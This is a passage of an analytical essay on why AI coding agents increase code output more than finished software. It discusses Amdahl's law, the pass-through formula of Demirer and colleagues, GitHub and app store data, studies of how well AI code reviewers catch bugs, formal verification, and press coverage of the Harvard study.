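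Where review is slow because too few developers know the code well enough, the remedy is mostly time. A developer may need months to learn an unfamiliar part of a large system well enough to notice what is missing from a change. Google's engineers have found that reviewing code is one way to learn it, so the extra reviewing firms do now may give them more qualified reviewers in a year or two. But developers also used to learn a system by writing code for it, and they probably learn less when an agent writes the code.

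## How much of a coding speedup reaches finished software

Even if review had not slowed down, firms would have gained less in finished software than in code, because writing code is only part of the work. The difference depends on how much of the work is coding and whether the other steps can handle more work.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from computer design. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the remaining parts limit the speed of the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any work made up of several steps. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by the factor

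1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose the saved-card change takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 are coding and 70 are planning, reviewing, testing and releasing. If an agent makes coding twice as fast, the total falls to 85 hours, an overall speedup of 1.18 times. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the total is 73 hours and the speedup is 1.37 times. If coding takes no time at all, 70 hours remain and the speedup is 1.43 times, which is the most the shop can gain from faster coding. This limit depends heavily on coding's share of the work, and would be 2.5 times if that share were 60%.

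The law assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. If longer reviews and extra corrections add 10 hours, even instant coding makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. The law also describes how long one change takes, while a firm cares more about how many changes it finishes in a month. That number rises by the same factor of 1.43 only if the people who used to write code can spend the time they save on planning, reviewing and testing. If they can only write more code, the queue of unfinished changes grows.

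### The pass-through formula

Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula in their May 2026 paper. In their model, each step combines what the previous step delivered with the human effort available at the current one. If the earlier step's output rises by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the current step's output rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

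The symbols mean the following:

- A is the increase at the earlier step. If developers write 180% more code, A is 2.8.
- θ (theta) is how strongly a step's output depends on what the earlier step delivers. If θ is 0.5, 1% more incoming code raises the step's output by about 0.5%.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input makes up for too little of the other. In code review, the inputs are pull requests and reviewers' time. If σ is close to 0, extra pull requests are useless without extra reviewing.
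- ρ (rho) contains no new information. It converts σ into an exponent.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ = 0.5, an example value from their appendix, a 2.8-fold increase in code multiplies the next step's output by [0.5 × 0.046 + 0.5]^(−1/3), or 1.24, where 0.046 is approximately 2.8^(−3). If the amount of code grows without limit, the 0.046 shrinks to zero and the multiplier becomes 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. A 2.8-fold increase therefore gives the firm nearly all the gain it can get from more code. Their estimate of θ is 0.75, which gives multipliers of 1.52 for the 2.8-fold increase and 1.59 for an unlimited one.

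The ceiling exists because ρ is negative whenever σ is below 1. As A grows, A^ρ then shrinks towards zero, and the result depends only on the human part, 1 − θ. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and A^ρ grows without limit. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes A^θ, which keeps rising, but slowly. With θ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in code gives ten times the output. σ would be above 1 for a step where extra AI output can replace human work. For example, agents might deliver such thorough tests with each change that a reviewer hardly had to read it.

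The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Output after a 2.8-fold increase at the earlier step | Output after an unlimited increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.47 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.60 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 1.67 times | no ceiling |

Economists call the idea behind the ceiling the weak-link argument. Demirer and colleagues trace it to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer studied products that require many tasks, where a failure in one ruins the value of the others. If ten tasks each succeed 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. If one of them succeeds only half the time, the product works about 46% of the time, and perfecting the other nine raises that only to 50%. Charles Jones extended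 the argument to whole economies in 2011, and in 2026 he showed that fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). For a share of 30% this is 1.43, the same as Amdahl's limit. The ceiling in Demirer and colleagues' formula reduces to Jones's when σ is 0.5.

The formula also implies that a tool helps more if it speeds up a later stage of the process. The model has six levels: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A gain in lines of code shrinks at each of the five levels after it, while a gain in pull requests shrinks at only two. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the pull requests raises them by 25%. Agents that submit their own pull requests should therefore do more for finished software than autocomplete, even if both produce the same amount of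 code.

### What happened on GitHub

To see how much of the gain remains in practice, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool, covering more than 100,000 developers. In a matched event study, they paired each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active one who never did, and compared their weekly work from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after.

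The comparison developers' records come from exactly one year earlier because, by 2025, many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, so comparing against them would have hidden part of the effect. People tend to try new tools when they are starting a busy period, so the researchers chose comparison developers who had submitted a pull request on the matching date. They also ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had a short burst of activity and no lasting gain. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on how much of the AI effect could come from busy periods.

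The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" work under a developer's supervision, while "autonomous agents" take a task and submit a pull request when they finish. The second column applies the formula to autocomplete, with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, starting from the measured rise in lines of code.

| | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, from the formula | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
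|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% | 658% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | not estimated |

The paper gets its headline results of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases by adding up the effects of the three kinds of tool. The National Bureau of Economic Research version and MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity* give the same totals. These totals combine effects on different people. The autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025, so the study did not follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. The 30% for releases also includes no effect from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

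Interactive agents raised releases by 20%. If they had only produced lines of code, the formula with the same σ and θ would limit the increase to about 9.5%, even with an unlimited supply of code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later levels, for instance by summarising changes and preparing pull requests. The large rise in pull requests from autonomous agents suggests the same.

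The averages give every developer equal weight, however little code they wrote to begin with. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the effect on the total amount of code is probably smaller than these averages suggest.

The release figures are weaker than the others. The researchers had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample, so the figures exclude people who published their first program with an agent's help. The results also varied by tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the estimates for users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were 1.3% and 0.2%, neither distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or more skilled developers may choose it, and the study can't separate these explanations.

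Writing code was evidently one of several limits on releases, and it matters less now. Quartz concluded from the study that writing code was never the bottleneck, and O'Reilly says much the same about coding in general. But if it had never held anyone back, making it faster would not have raised releases at all.

### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

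Total use of the new apps did not rise. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on the two Google stores) from the apps' first three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. Chrome's totals fell, but they had been falling before agents arrived. Quartz's summary that fewer people were using the apps could therefore be true only of Chrome extensions.

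The share of new apps that hardly anyone used also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

One explanation is that AI makes it easy to publish apps that are not worth using. Another is that people have limited time for apps and the stores have limited room on their search pages, so even good new apps would mostly take users from each other. The study doesn't show which is right. Under the second explanation, developers could still be finishing useful software, so the app results are weaker evidence of a production bottleneck than the GitHub results. The app results also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

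### Comparison with firms and delivery data

The gains in code on GitHub are much larger than those Chen and Stratton measured, partly because their firm-wide averages include developers who don't use an agent. Firms also employ mostly active developers, who gained least on GitHub.

The studies agree much better about what happens after a pull request is opened. On GitHub, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so about 31% of the gain reached releases. In the November version of the Harvard study, as Woodruff reports it, pull requests rose by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, a pass-through of about 38%. The Harvard estimate is imprecise, and releases and resolved issues are different measures, but both studies suggest that well over half of the gain is lost between submitting code and finishing software.

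Review is probably not the only reason that part of a coding speedup never reaches finished software. Many public projects have a single owner who can merge code without anyone's approval. If waiting for approval were the whole problem, these projects should have turned nearly all their extra code into releases. But their owners still have to test the program, decide what belongs in the next version and fix what breaks. That would explain why the loss is as large on GitHub as in companies with strict review, though this is a guess, because Demirer and colleagues don't report how many of their developers worked alone.

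A smaller study, Quispe's *Coding Beyond Your Training* (2026), also finds that agents let people start more work. It followed 5,838 GitHub developers over 28 months and compared those who had begun using Claude Code with those who had not yet begun. Users made 41 more commits a month, contributed to 1.5 more projects and used 0.83 more programming languages. Working on more projects, some in unfamiliar languages, is useful in itself, but may leave less time to finish each one.

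CircleCI's data on automated workflows measure the later steps more directly. According to O'Reilly, workflow activity rose 59% overall but fell 7% on the main branch of the median team, so the typical team seems to have merged slightly less while running many more checks on unfinished work.

The figures don't quite establish O'Reilly's conclusion that less code reaches production. The 59% is a total, and a few very busy teams can raise a total a lot without affecting the median. An agent may also run the same checks ten times on one change, which adds activity but no code. A team that merges fewer, larger changes would show less activity on its main branch without delivering less. The CircleCI figures also include teams regardless of how much they use AI, so they can't isolate its effect, which the Harvard comparison is meant to do.

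DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, had more favourable results. According to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, DORA linked AI adoption to higher throughput (teams deliver changes faster and more often) and greater instability (changes fail and need repair more often). This is weaker evidence than either of the two economic studies, because teams that adopt AI may have been faster anyway. But both studies found some increase in finished software, so DORA's results are more consistent with them than CircleCI's median is.

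The instability may also explain part of the lost gain. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular open-source projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Each fix is another pull request, so it raises the count of submitted code without adding a feature.

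However, the agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to its own changes. People therefore spend less time on these fixes than one would expect from the number of them, although somebody usually still has to approve them.

### Human effort at the later steps

The formula's weakest point is that it holds human effort at the later steps fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, made because the full problem has no simple solution. But firms can move people between steps, and those in the Harvard study moved a good deal of labour from coding to review.

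In a small extension of the model, a firm gains much more from faster coding if it can move developers' time into review. Suppose its developers start out spending half their time coding and half reviewing, with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5. If reviewing time stays fixed, unlimited code raises output to 1.26 times its old level, as before. If coding takes no time and everyone reviews instead, reviewing time doubles and output reaches 2.52 times its old level. If an agent makes coding 2.8 times as productive, the firm does best by putting about two thirds of its developers' time into review, which raises output to 1.52 times its old level, compared with 1.24 times if reviewing time stays fixed.

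This is the best case, because it assumes that developers are as useful at reviewing code as at writing it. If only two people at a firm understand the payment code, the other developers can't start reviewing it straight away. Firms therefore probably end up between the two results, nearer the lower one at first.

Review effort per change can also fall. Awan found that reviewers in open-source projects became quicker and more permissive, with or without agents. If a firm's reviewers did the same, the formula would show the firm finishing more software with the same staff, even though part of that gain would come from less thorough checking.

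In the longer run, firms can change the steps themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which the firm chooses where people check the AI's work. If the AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last result, but a mistake at any step can spoil it.

Suppose an agent does a task in four steps and repeats any work that fails a person's check. If each step succeeds half the time, checking after every step takes 8 checks on average, while checking only at the end takes 16, because all four steps rarely succeed together. At a 90% success rate, the averages are about 4.4 and 1.5. If all checks take equally long, checking only at the end takes less time once the success rate passes about 63%. A firm may therefore gain little from several improvements in AI and then a lot from the next one,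 once it becomes worth reorganising the work. Estimates from firms that have only added agents to their old process would not include the gain from reorganising.

Reorganisation and releases take time, so thirty weeks may be too short to see the full effect. In the GitHub study, commits jumped as soon as developers adopted an agent, but releases rose gradually over the following months. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American factories with Census data from 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting industrial AI lowered productivity at first and raised it later. In the meantime, the factories accumulated more half-finished goods, much as software firms now accumulate unreviewed pull requests. Factory machines and work are very different from software development, though, so the comparison shows only that disappointing early results need not last.

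### How firm the ceiling is

The evidence that much of a coding gain gets lost is good, but the evidence for a fixed ceiling is much weaker because it depends on σ being below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete results alone, assumed it is the same at every level, and call the exercise suggestive. Their low value comes mainly from the first drop in the table, from 228% more lines to 51% more files. Most of the loss occurred at that step, as it should when σ is low.

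Lines of code are an erratic measure, however. Before adopting autocomplete, developers in the sample changed a mean of about 42,000 lines a week, but the median was about 2,200. A few enormous files probably account for much of the mean. The researchers trimmed extreme values and compared each developer with her own past, which helps, but lines are still not a good measure of work.

The case for a low σ depends largely on the figure for lines of code. If the calculation starts instead from the 51% rise in files, σ = 1, at which there is no ceiling, fits the four later autocomplete figures with θ = 0.65 about as well as σ = 0.25 does with θ = 0.75.

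The two versions give similar results for gains of the size seen so far. With two further steps, the 35.7% increase in pull requests at the Harvard firms leads to 14.7% more finished software if σ = 0.25 and 13.8% more if σ = 1. Both figures are close to the November estimate of 13.7%, though that estimate is too imprecise to be strong confirmation. But the versions differ greatly for large gains. A tenfold increase in pull requests would lead to 32% more finished software with σ = 0.25 and 165% more with σ = 1.

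Pull requests may soon rise enough to show which value of σ is closer. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), the number of pull requests that began as an agent's draft grew about sixfold between March and September 2026, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. That growth and the change in share imply that total pull requests rose to roughly two and a half times their March level. Some of the increase comes from new users, so each developer didn't necessarily submit that much more. But a firm whose own pull requests grew by as much would finish about 28% more software if σ = 0.25 and about 47% more if σ = 1. A study as large as the Harvard one might be able to detect that difference.

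## Whether machines can take over the checking

Chen and Stratton end the November version of their paper with two simulations of the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, an average of about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, he reports, output rises 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

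A firm whose agents keep getting faster can move people from coding to review, but only until everyone is reviewing. After that, output can't grow unless review gets faster. At the firms in the Harvard study, developers seem to spend roughly equal time on coding and review once they have agents, so output could at most double even if coding took no time. The simulated limit is lower, as one would expect if some developers can't review unfamiliar code well. If review keeps pace with coding, the limit disappears and output grows as fast as the two steps do. The higher figure therefore implies that both would be about 4.4 times as fast by 2031.

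The formula from Demirer and colleagues gives similar results. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, a 4.4-fold increase in code raises output by 57% if reviewers get no faster, and by about 340% if they also become 4.4 times as productive. The close match is partly luck, since the two models differ, but it shows how little the lower figure depends on coding speed, since 57% is already close to the formula's 59% limit when reviewers get no faster.

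Both simulations are extreme cases. Review probably won't stay this slow for five years, and MIT Sloan reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks eventually. How much faster review gets depends mostly on how much of it AI can do and whether people then stop doing that part themselves.

### AI review at the firms in the study

By March 2026 nearly 80% of the firms had tried AI review tools. But according to Pipeline Mag's account of the August version, only 10.8% of pull requests received any AI review, and AI accounted for 23.3% of all review comments. On the pull requests they reviewed, the tools therefore wrote, on average, about twice as many comments as a typical pull request receives in total.

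These figures make the 35% rise in comments per pull request harder to interpret. If that count includes comments by AI tools, and firms had hardly used such tools before they adopted agents, the tools could account for most of the rise. They are less likely to explain the near doubling in requests for changes. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests on GitHub and found that AI tools only commented and that no pull request had a formal request for changes from an AI tool alone.

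Firms with AI review didn't use it on about nine in ten pull requests, so the slowdown in review at those firms doesn't show that AI review fails.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer on 1,000 code changes with known bugs from 98 public projects. ("Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.) Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half the cases and missed it in the other half, where somebody fixed it later. The AI reviewer could explore the whole project as it stood at the time, had no hint that there was a bug, and ranked its comments by severity. A case counted as a success if one of the top five comments identified the bug.

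| Reviewer | Bugs that people had caught | Bugs that people had missed | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Reviews by three different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | 59.8% | $6.24 |

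The two Claude models are only five months apart, and stronger models have come out since. Opus 5 took about ten minutes per review. At $100 an hour, $2.97 pays for less than two minutes of an engineer's reviewing time.

Opus 5's more impressive result is on the bugs that people had missed. It found nearly two thirds of them, so a firm that added it to its human reviewers would catch 82% of all the bugs in the test, compared with 50% with people alone. The 50% follows from how the researchers built the test, though it is close to the share they found when collecting bugs. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found, so it can't show how AI and people compare on those.

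Yang, He and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company, and the agents' bug detection fell by up to 25.5%. A reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other parts of the system. This difference explained only about a fifth of the drop, and unfamiliar business rules may explain some of the remainder. The Harvard firms' code is also mostly private, so the lower results are probably the better guide to what they could expect, although few can have repositories as large as this company's.

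Other tests give lower or more varied results:

- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that the best of nine systems caught about a third of known defects in 174 changes to public Python projects. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave some of them nothing but the changed lines.
- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight newer models on 265 real security flaws in critical software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1%, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol at the top.
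- *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews that run over several rounds, as many real ones do. The models, again older ones, missed many defects that only became apparent as the discussion and the code changed.

A reviewer that comments on everything would catch many bugs but waste a lot of time, so false alarms matter too. Yang, He and colleagues didn't measure them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence. It analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. In a sample of AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted, 28.7% were wrong. If the same is true of all the unadopted ones, about a quarter of everything the AI suggested was wrong. But in another 24% of the sample,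 the developer solved the problem differently, so the comment was still useful. The data end in November 2025, and newer models probably raise fewer false alarms.

A review tool can also make useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments seemed would greatly overestimate its ability to find defects.

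The effect on speed is less clear. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 207 public projects and 1.02 million pull requests. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision per thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 days, from 8.5. In projects that waited for agents and then adopted them quickly, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers got no faster. Time per thousand lines can fall because changes get bigger, but fewer pull requests waited more than two days for a decision, so part of the gain is probably real.

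The same study found no improvement in review quality, and by its measure quality was often worse when AI took part. That measure is weak, though. It counts warning signs in the review process, and the one that rose was the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs one AI tool on every pull request will show that sign regardless of how good the tool is.

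Chowdhury and Ferdous found that developers merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people reviewed. They attribute part of the difference to poor AI comments. It seems at least as likely that nobody was interested in many of the pull requests that only AI reviewed, which would explain why people neither reviewed nor merged them.

Yang, He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI reviews. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A tool that people use alongside their own reading of the code can improve software, but it speeds up review only if they read less.

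### Why AI reviewers may share the author's errors

Suppose an agent builds the saved-card feature on the assumption that each customer account belongs to one person. The online shop actually lets families share an account, so the new page would show a teenager her parents' cards. The agent's tests make the same assumption, and they all pass. A second copy of the same model then reviews the pull request. It has the same work item and general knowledge as the first, and no information about family accounts, so it will probably approve the change, whereas a colleague who had once answered a complaint about a shared account would not.

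Models from different companies have some of the same problem, because they learn from much the same public code and rely on the same description of the change. In one case from Yang, He and colleagues, involving the web-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both explained what the condition should do, and the models accepted the explanation without checking that the code matched it.

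The combined reviews in the table give some idea of how common shared errors are. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 42.7% of the bugs. If three such reviews missed bugs independently, all three would miss the same bug 8% of the time (0.427³), and together they would catch 92%. In the test, three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 60.8%, and combined reviews by three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, caught 59.8%. Another agent merged each set of three reviews and may have thrown out some correct findings, so the true overlap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a second or third AI reviewer adds much less than its detection rate would imply.

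*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and for 93.4% of them, no second tool flagged the same place. Osmani concludes that teams with a lot at stake should run two tools of different design. But if each tool had caught most of the serious bugs, the tools would have flagged many of the same places. The small overlap suggests that most of the comments were about minor matters, or that each tool missed most of what there was to find.

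Models can still improve their work by checking it themselves. When Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews, every model caught more defects, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Much AI review in practice is self-review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests written by an AI agent and reviewed by an AI tool. The same product did both in 84% of them. However, a product can use different models for writing and reviewing, and people may have reviewed many of these changes too.

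### Where a computer can check the work

A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs. With Lean, the best-known one, the author writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, however plausible the explanation for it. Nobody has to read an agent's failed attempts, even if it makes a thousand of them before finding a valid proof.

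This is one reason people could accept AI's results in mathematics so quickly in autumn 2026. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes on his blog that all three proofs came with versions for Lean.

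Computers can check software in a similar way. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

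A proof checker can't determine whether the proven statement is the one people wanted. Suppose the online shop asks for a proof that its software never charges an expired card. Code that never charges any card would pass. Someone has to notice that the shop also needs valid cards to work. Someone must also check the proof's assumptions, for example that the payment provider reports expiry dates correctly.

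Mathematicians have the same task, but it is smaller for a famous conjecture such as VP ≠ VNP. Experts agreed decades ago on what the conjecture means, so mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the Lean version states the same thing. For software, people usually have to work out the statement themselves, and it may be narrower than it sounds. In one of Anthropic's examples, a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size.

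The saving can still be large, because people review the property once and the computer checks it again after every change. At such a step, more drafts lead to more finished work without more human effort, so the ceiling from the pass-through formula doesn't apply. This approach suits memory errors, leaked card numbers and wrong totals. But nobody can state as a theorem that a checkout page is easy to use or that the next developer will understand the code.

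Ordinary automated tests are a more limited form of the same idea. They run quickly and give the same result each time, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, recommends using such fixed checks alongside AI reviewers. This makes sense because the two miss different errors. An AI reviewer may overlook a wrong total because the code around it looks tidy, but a test that checks the total will still fail. The reviewer, in turn, may notice a case that nobody wrote a test for.

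### What firms gain and risk by reviewing less

Without proofs, the higher simulation more or less requires people to stop reading most of the code. If the same reviewers read at the same speed, a firm can finish 4.4 times as much software only if 77% of the changes skip human review. If the firm doubles its reviewing capacity by moving people from coding, about 55% of the changes must still skip it.

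Some projects already merge agents' code without human review. Barnett cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in a large public collection from 2025 had no record of human review. According to Osmani, the analytics company Faros AI found that merges without review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. He thinks nobody decided on this and reviewers just couldn't keep up. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found more deliberate choices. Among public projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The share of projects that reviewed none of their agents' changes also fell over time.

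Whether human review is worth its cost depends on the change. Suppose a half-hour review costs $50, one change in 25 contains a bug, and reviewers catch half of the bugs. The firm then spends $2,500 on 50 reviews for each bug they catch. That is worth paying for code that handles payments, but not for an internal page that three people use.

Human reviewers add much less when a good AI reviewer also checks the code. In Yang, He and colleagues' public test, Opus 5 caught 72% of the bugs alone and 82% together with people, so people added about 10 percentage points, compared with 50 when they worked alone. Each additional bug they caught would cost about $12,000 instead of $2,500. On these figures, a firm that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would let fewer bugs through than before. That advantage could disappear on private code. If detection fell by the full 25.5%, Opus 5 would catch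 only about half of the bugs, about the same share as people caught alone in the public test.

The calculation counts only bugs, but review has other purposes. Yang, He and colleagues found that people were much better than agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain. Over 95% of the AI comments that *Human-AI Synergy* classified pointed out defects or suggested improvements. By contrast, 31% of people's comments on human-written code were about understanding it, such as questions about why the author had done something. If one agent writes a change and another approves it, perhaps no one at the firm can answer such questions. Austin Brown, an engineer whom AAIF quotes, calls the result "comprehension debt". A developer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the code well enough to repair it if it breaks at night. Saving half an hour of a reviewer's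 time could therefore lose the firm a night's sales.

Osmani would let a configuration file change through with an automatic check and a glance, but would give payment code tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows the system. Yang, He and colleagues similarly think the evidence supports removing people from review only for narrow changes with little at stake. That limit seems right for now, but it could loosen quickly if detection rates keep rising as they did in 2026.

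A firm may also cut review much further than it intends to, because its usual measurements don't show whether reviews are getting faster or less thorough. Woodruff worries that the 341.4% figure will pressure managers to speed up approvals. The time to approval falls whether they use smaller changes, better tests and tools that help reviewers understand the code, or let more changes through automatically and set targets for merging time.

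Other measurements don't help much. Fewer comments can mean cleaner code or less careful reading. Resolved issues, the Harvard study's own measure of finished software, would rise in both cases. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* gives an example of how little an approval may mean. After an agent summarised a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. The reviewer may have been right, but the record would look the same if they had read only the summary.

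Outages and expensive repairs do reveal the difference, but often months later. To find out sooner, a firm could occasionally slip a known bug into a pull request, block that request from being merged, and compare how many of these bugs reviewers catch before and after the firm speeds up approval. It could also ask someone who approved a change last week to explain what the change does.

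## How companies and commentators responded to the study

Most people who responded to the Harvard study in print agreed that code review had become the bottleneck. They disagreed about why and about what firms should do, and hardly any of them examined the study's method.

### Jellyfish's explanations

Jellyfish responded first, in its March post on the preliminary version. Arcolano gave five possible reasons why faster coding had not led to significantly more features:

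- Coding was never what held many teams back. They also wait for requirements, design decisions, reviews, tests, deployment and other teams.
- Developers put the time they save into other useful work, such as testing or tidying up old code.
- Firms have not used AI for long enough to see an effect on their larger results.
- The work itself is changing. Developers may be writing sturdier or better documented code, which doesn't add features.
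- Firms play it safe and give AI low-risk work, such as old bugs.

The later versions of the study best fit the explanation that other steps, such as review, cause the delay. In March, Arcolano listed review among several possible delays, and by August it was Chen and Stratton's main result. The explanation that code became sturdier now looks less likely, since reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests. It is still unclear whether firms give agents only low-risk work. Chen and Stratton could test this by sorting the work items that firms assigned before and after adopting agents, as they did for coding assistants.

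Arcolano advised companies to "take the leap" and use AI on the work that matters most, accepting more risk. That advice made more sense before the August version. If the online shop moved its agent from old bugs to the checkout, the extra pull requests would go for review to the two people who know the payment code.

The post also suits Jellyfish's commercial interest. All five reasons are compatible with AI tools being worth their price, so they give customers who bought the tools no reason to regret it.

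This interest affects the post more than the study, because Jellyfish had no say over the paper's scientific content. But the two sides work closely together. Chen and Stratton wrote about their results on assistants for Jellyfish's blog, and in the August version of the paper they thank Arcolano and three of his colleagues for their expertise. Researchers who use a company's data usually need such help. The proprietary data are a more serious limitation, because other economists can't rerun the analysis without Jellyfish's permission.

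### What the October headlines left out

Press coverage of the August version began on October 12, when the technology site Ars Technica reported on it. Slashdot, many of whose readers are programmers, reproduced long extracts in *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). According to the extracts, the number of resolved issues and epics "did not change in a statistically significant way", which is a weaker claim than the headline.

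Other outlets made stronger claims. The German site WinFuture's *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026) reported that developers ultimately save no time. The French site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, wrote that slower review entirely cancels the time saved on writing. The August data don't support either claim, because they are consistent with a rise in finished software of up to 12%.

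The headlines also used the present tense, although the data had ended in March and many readers were using stronger models by October.

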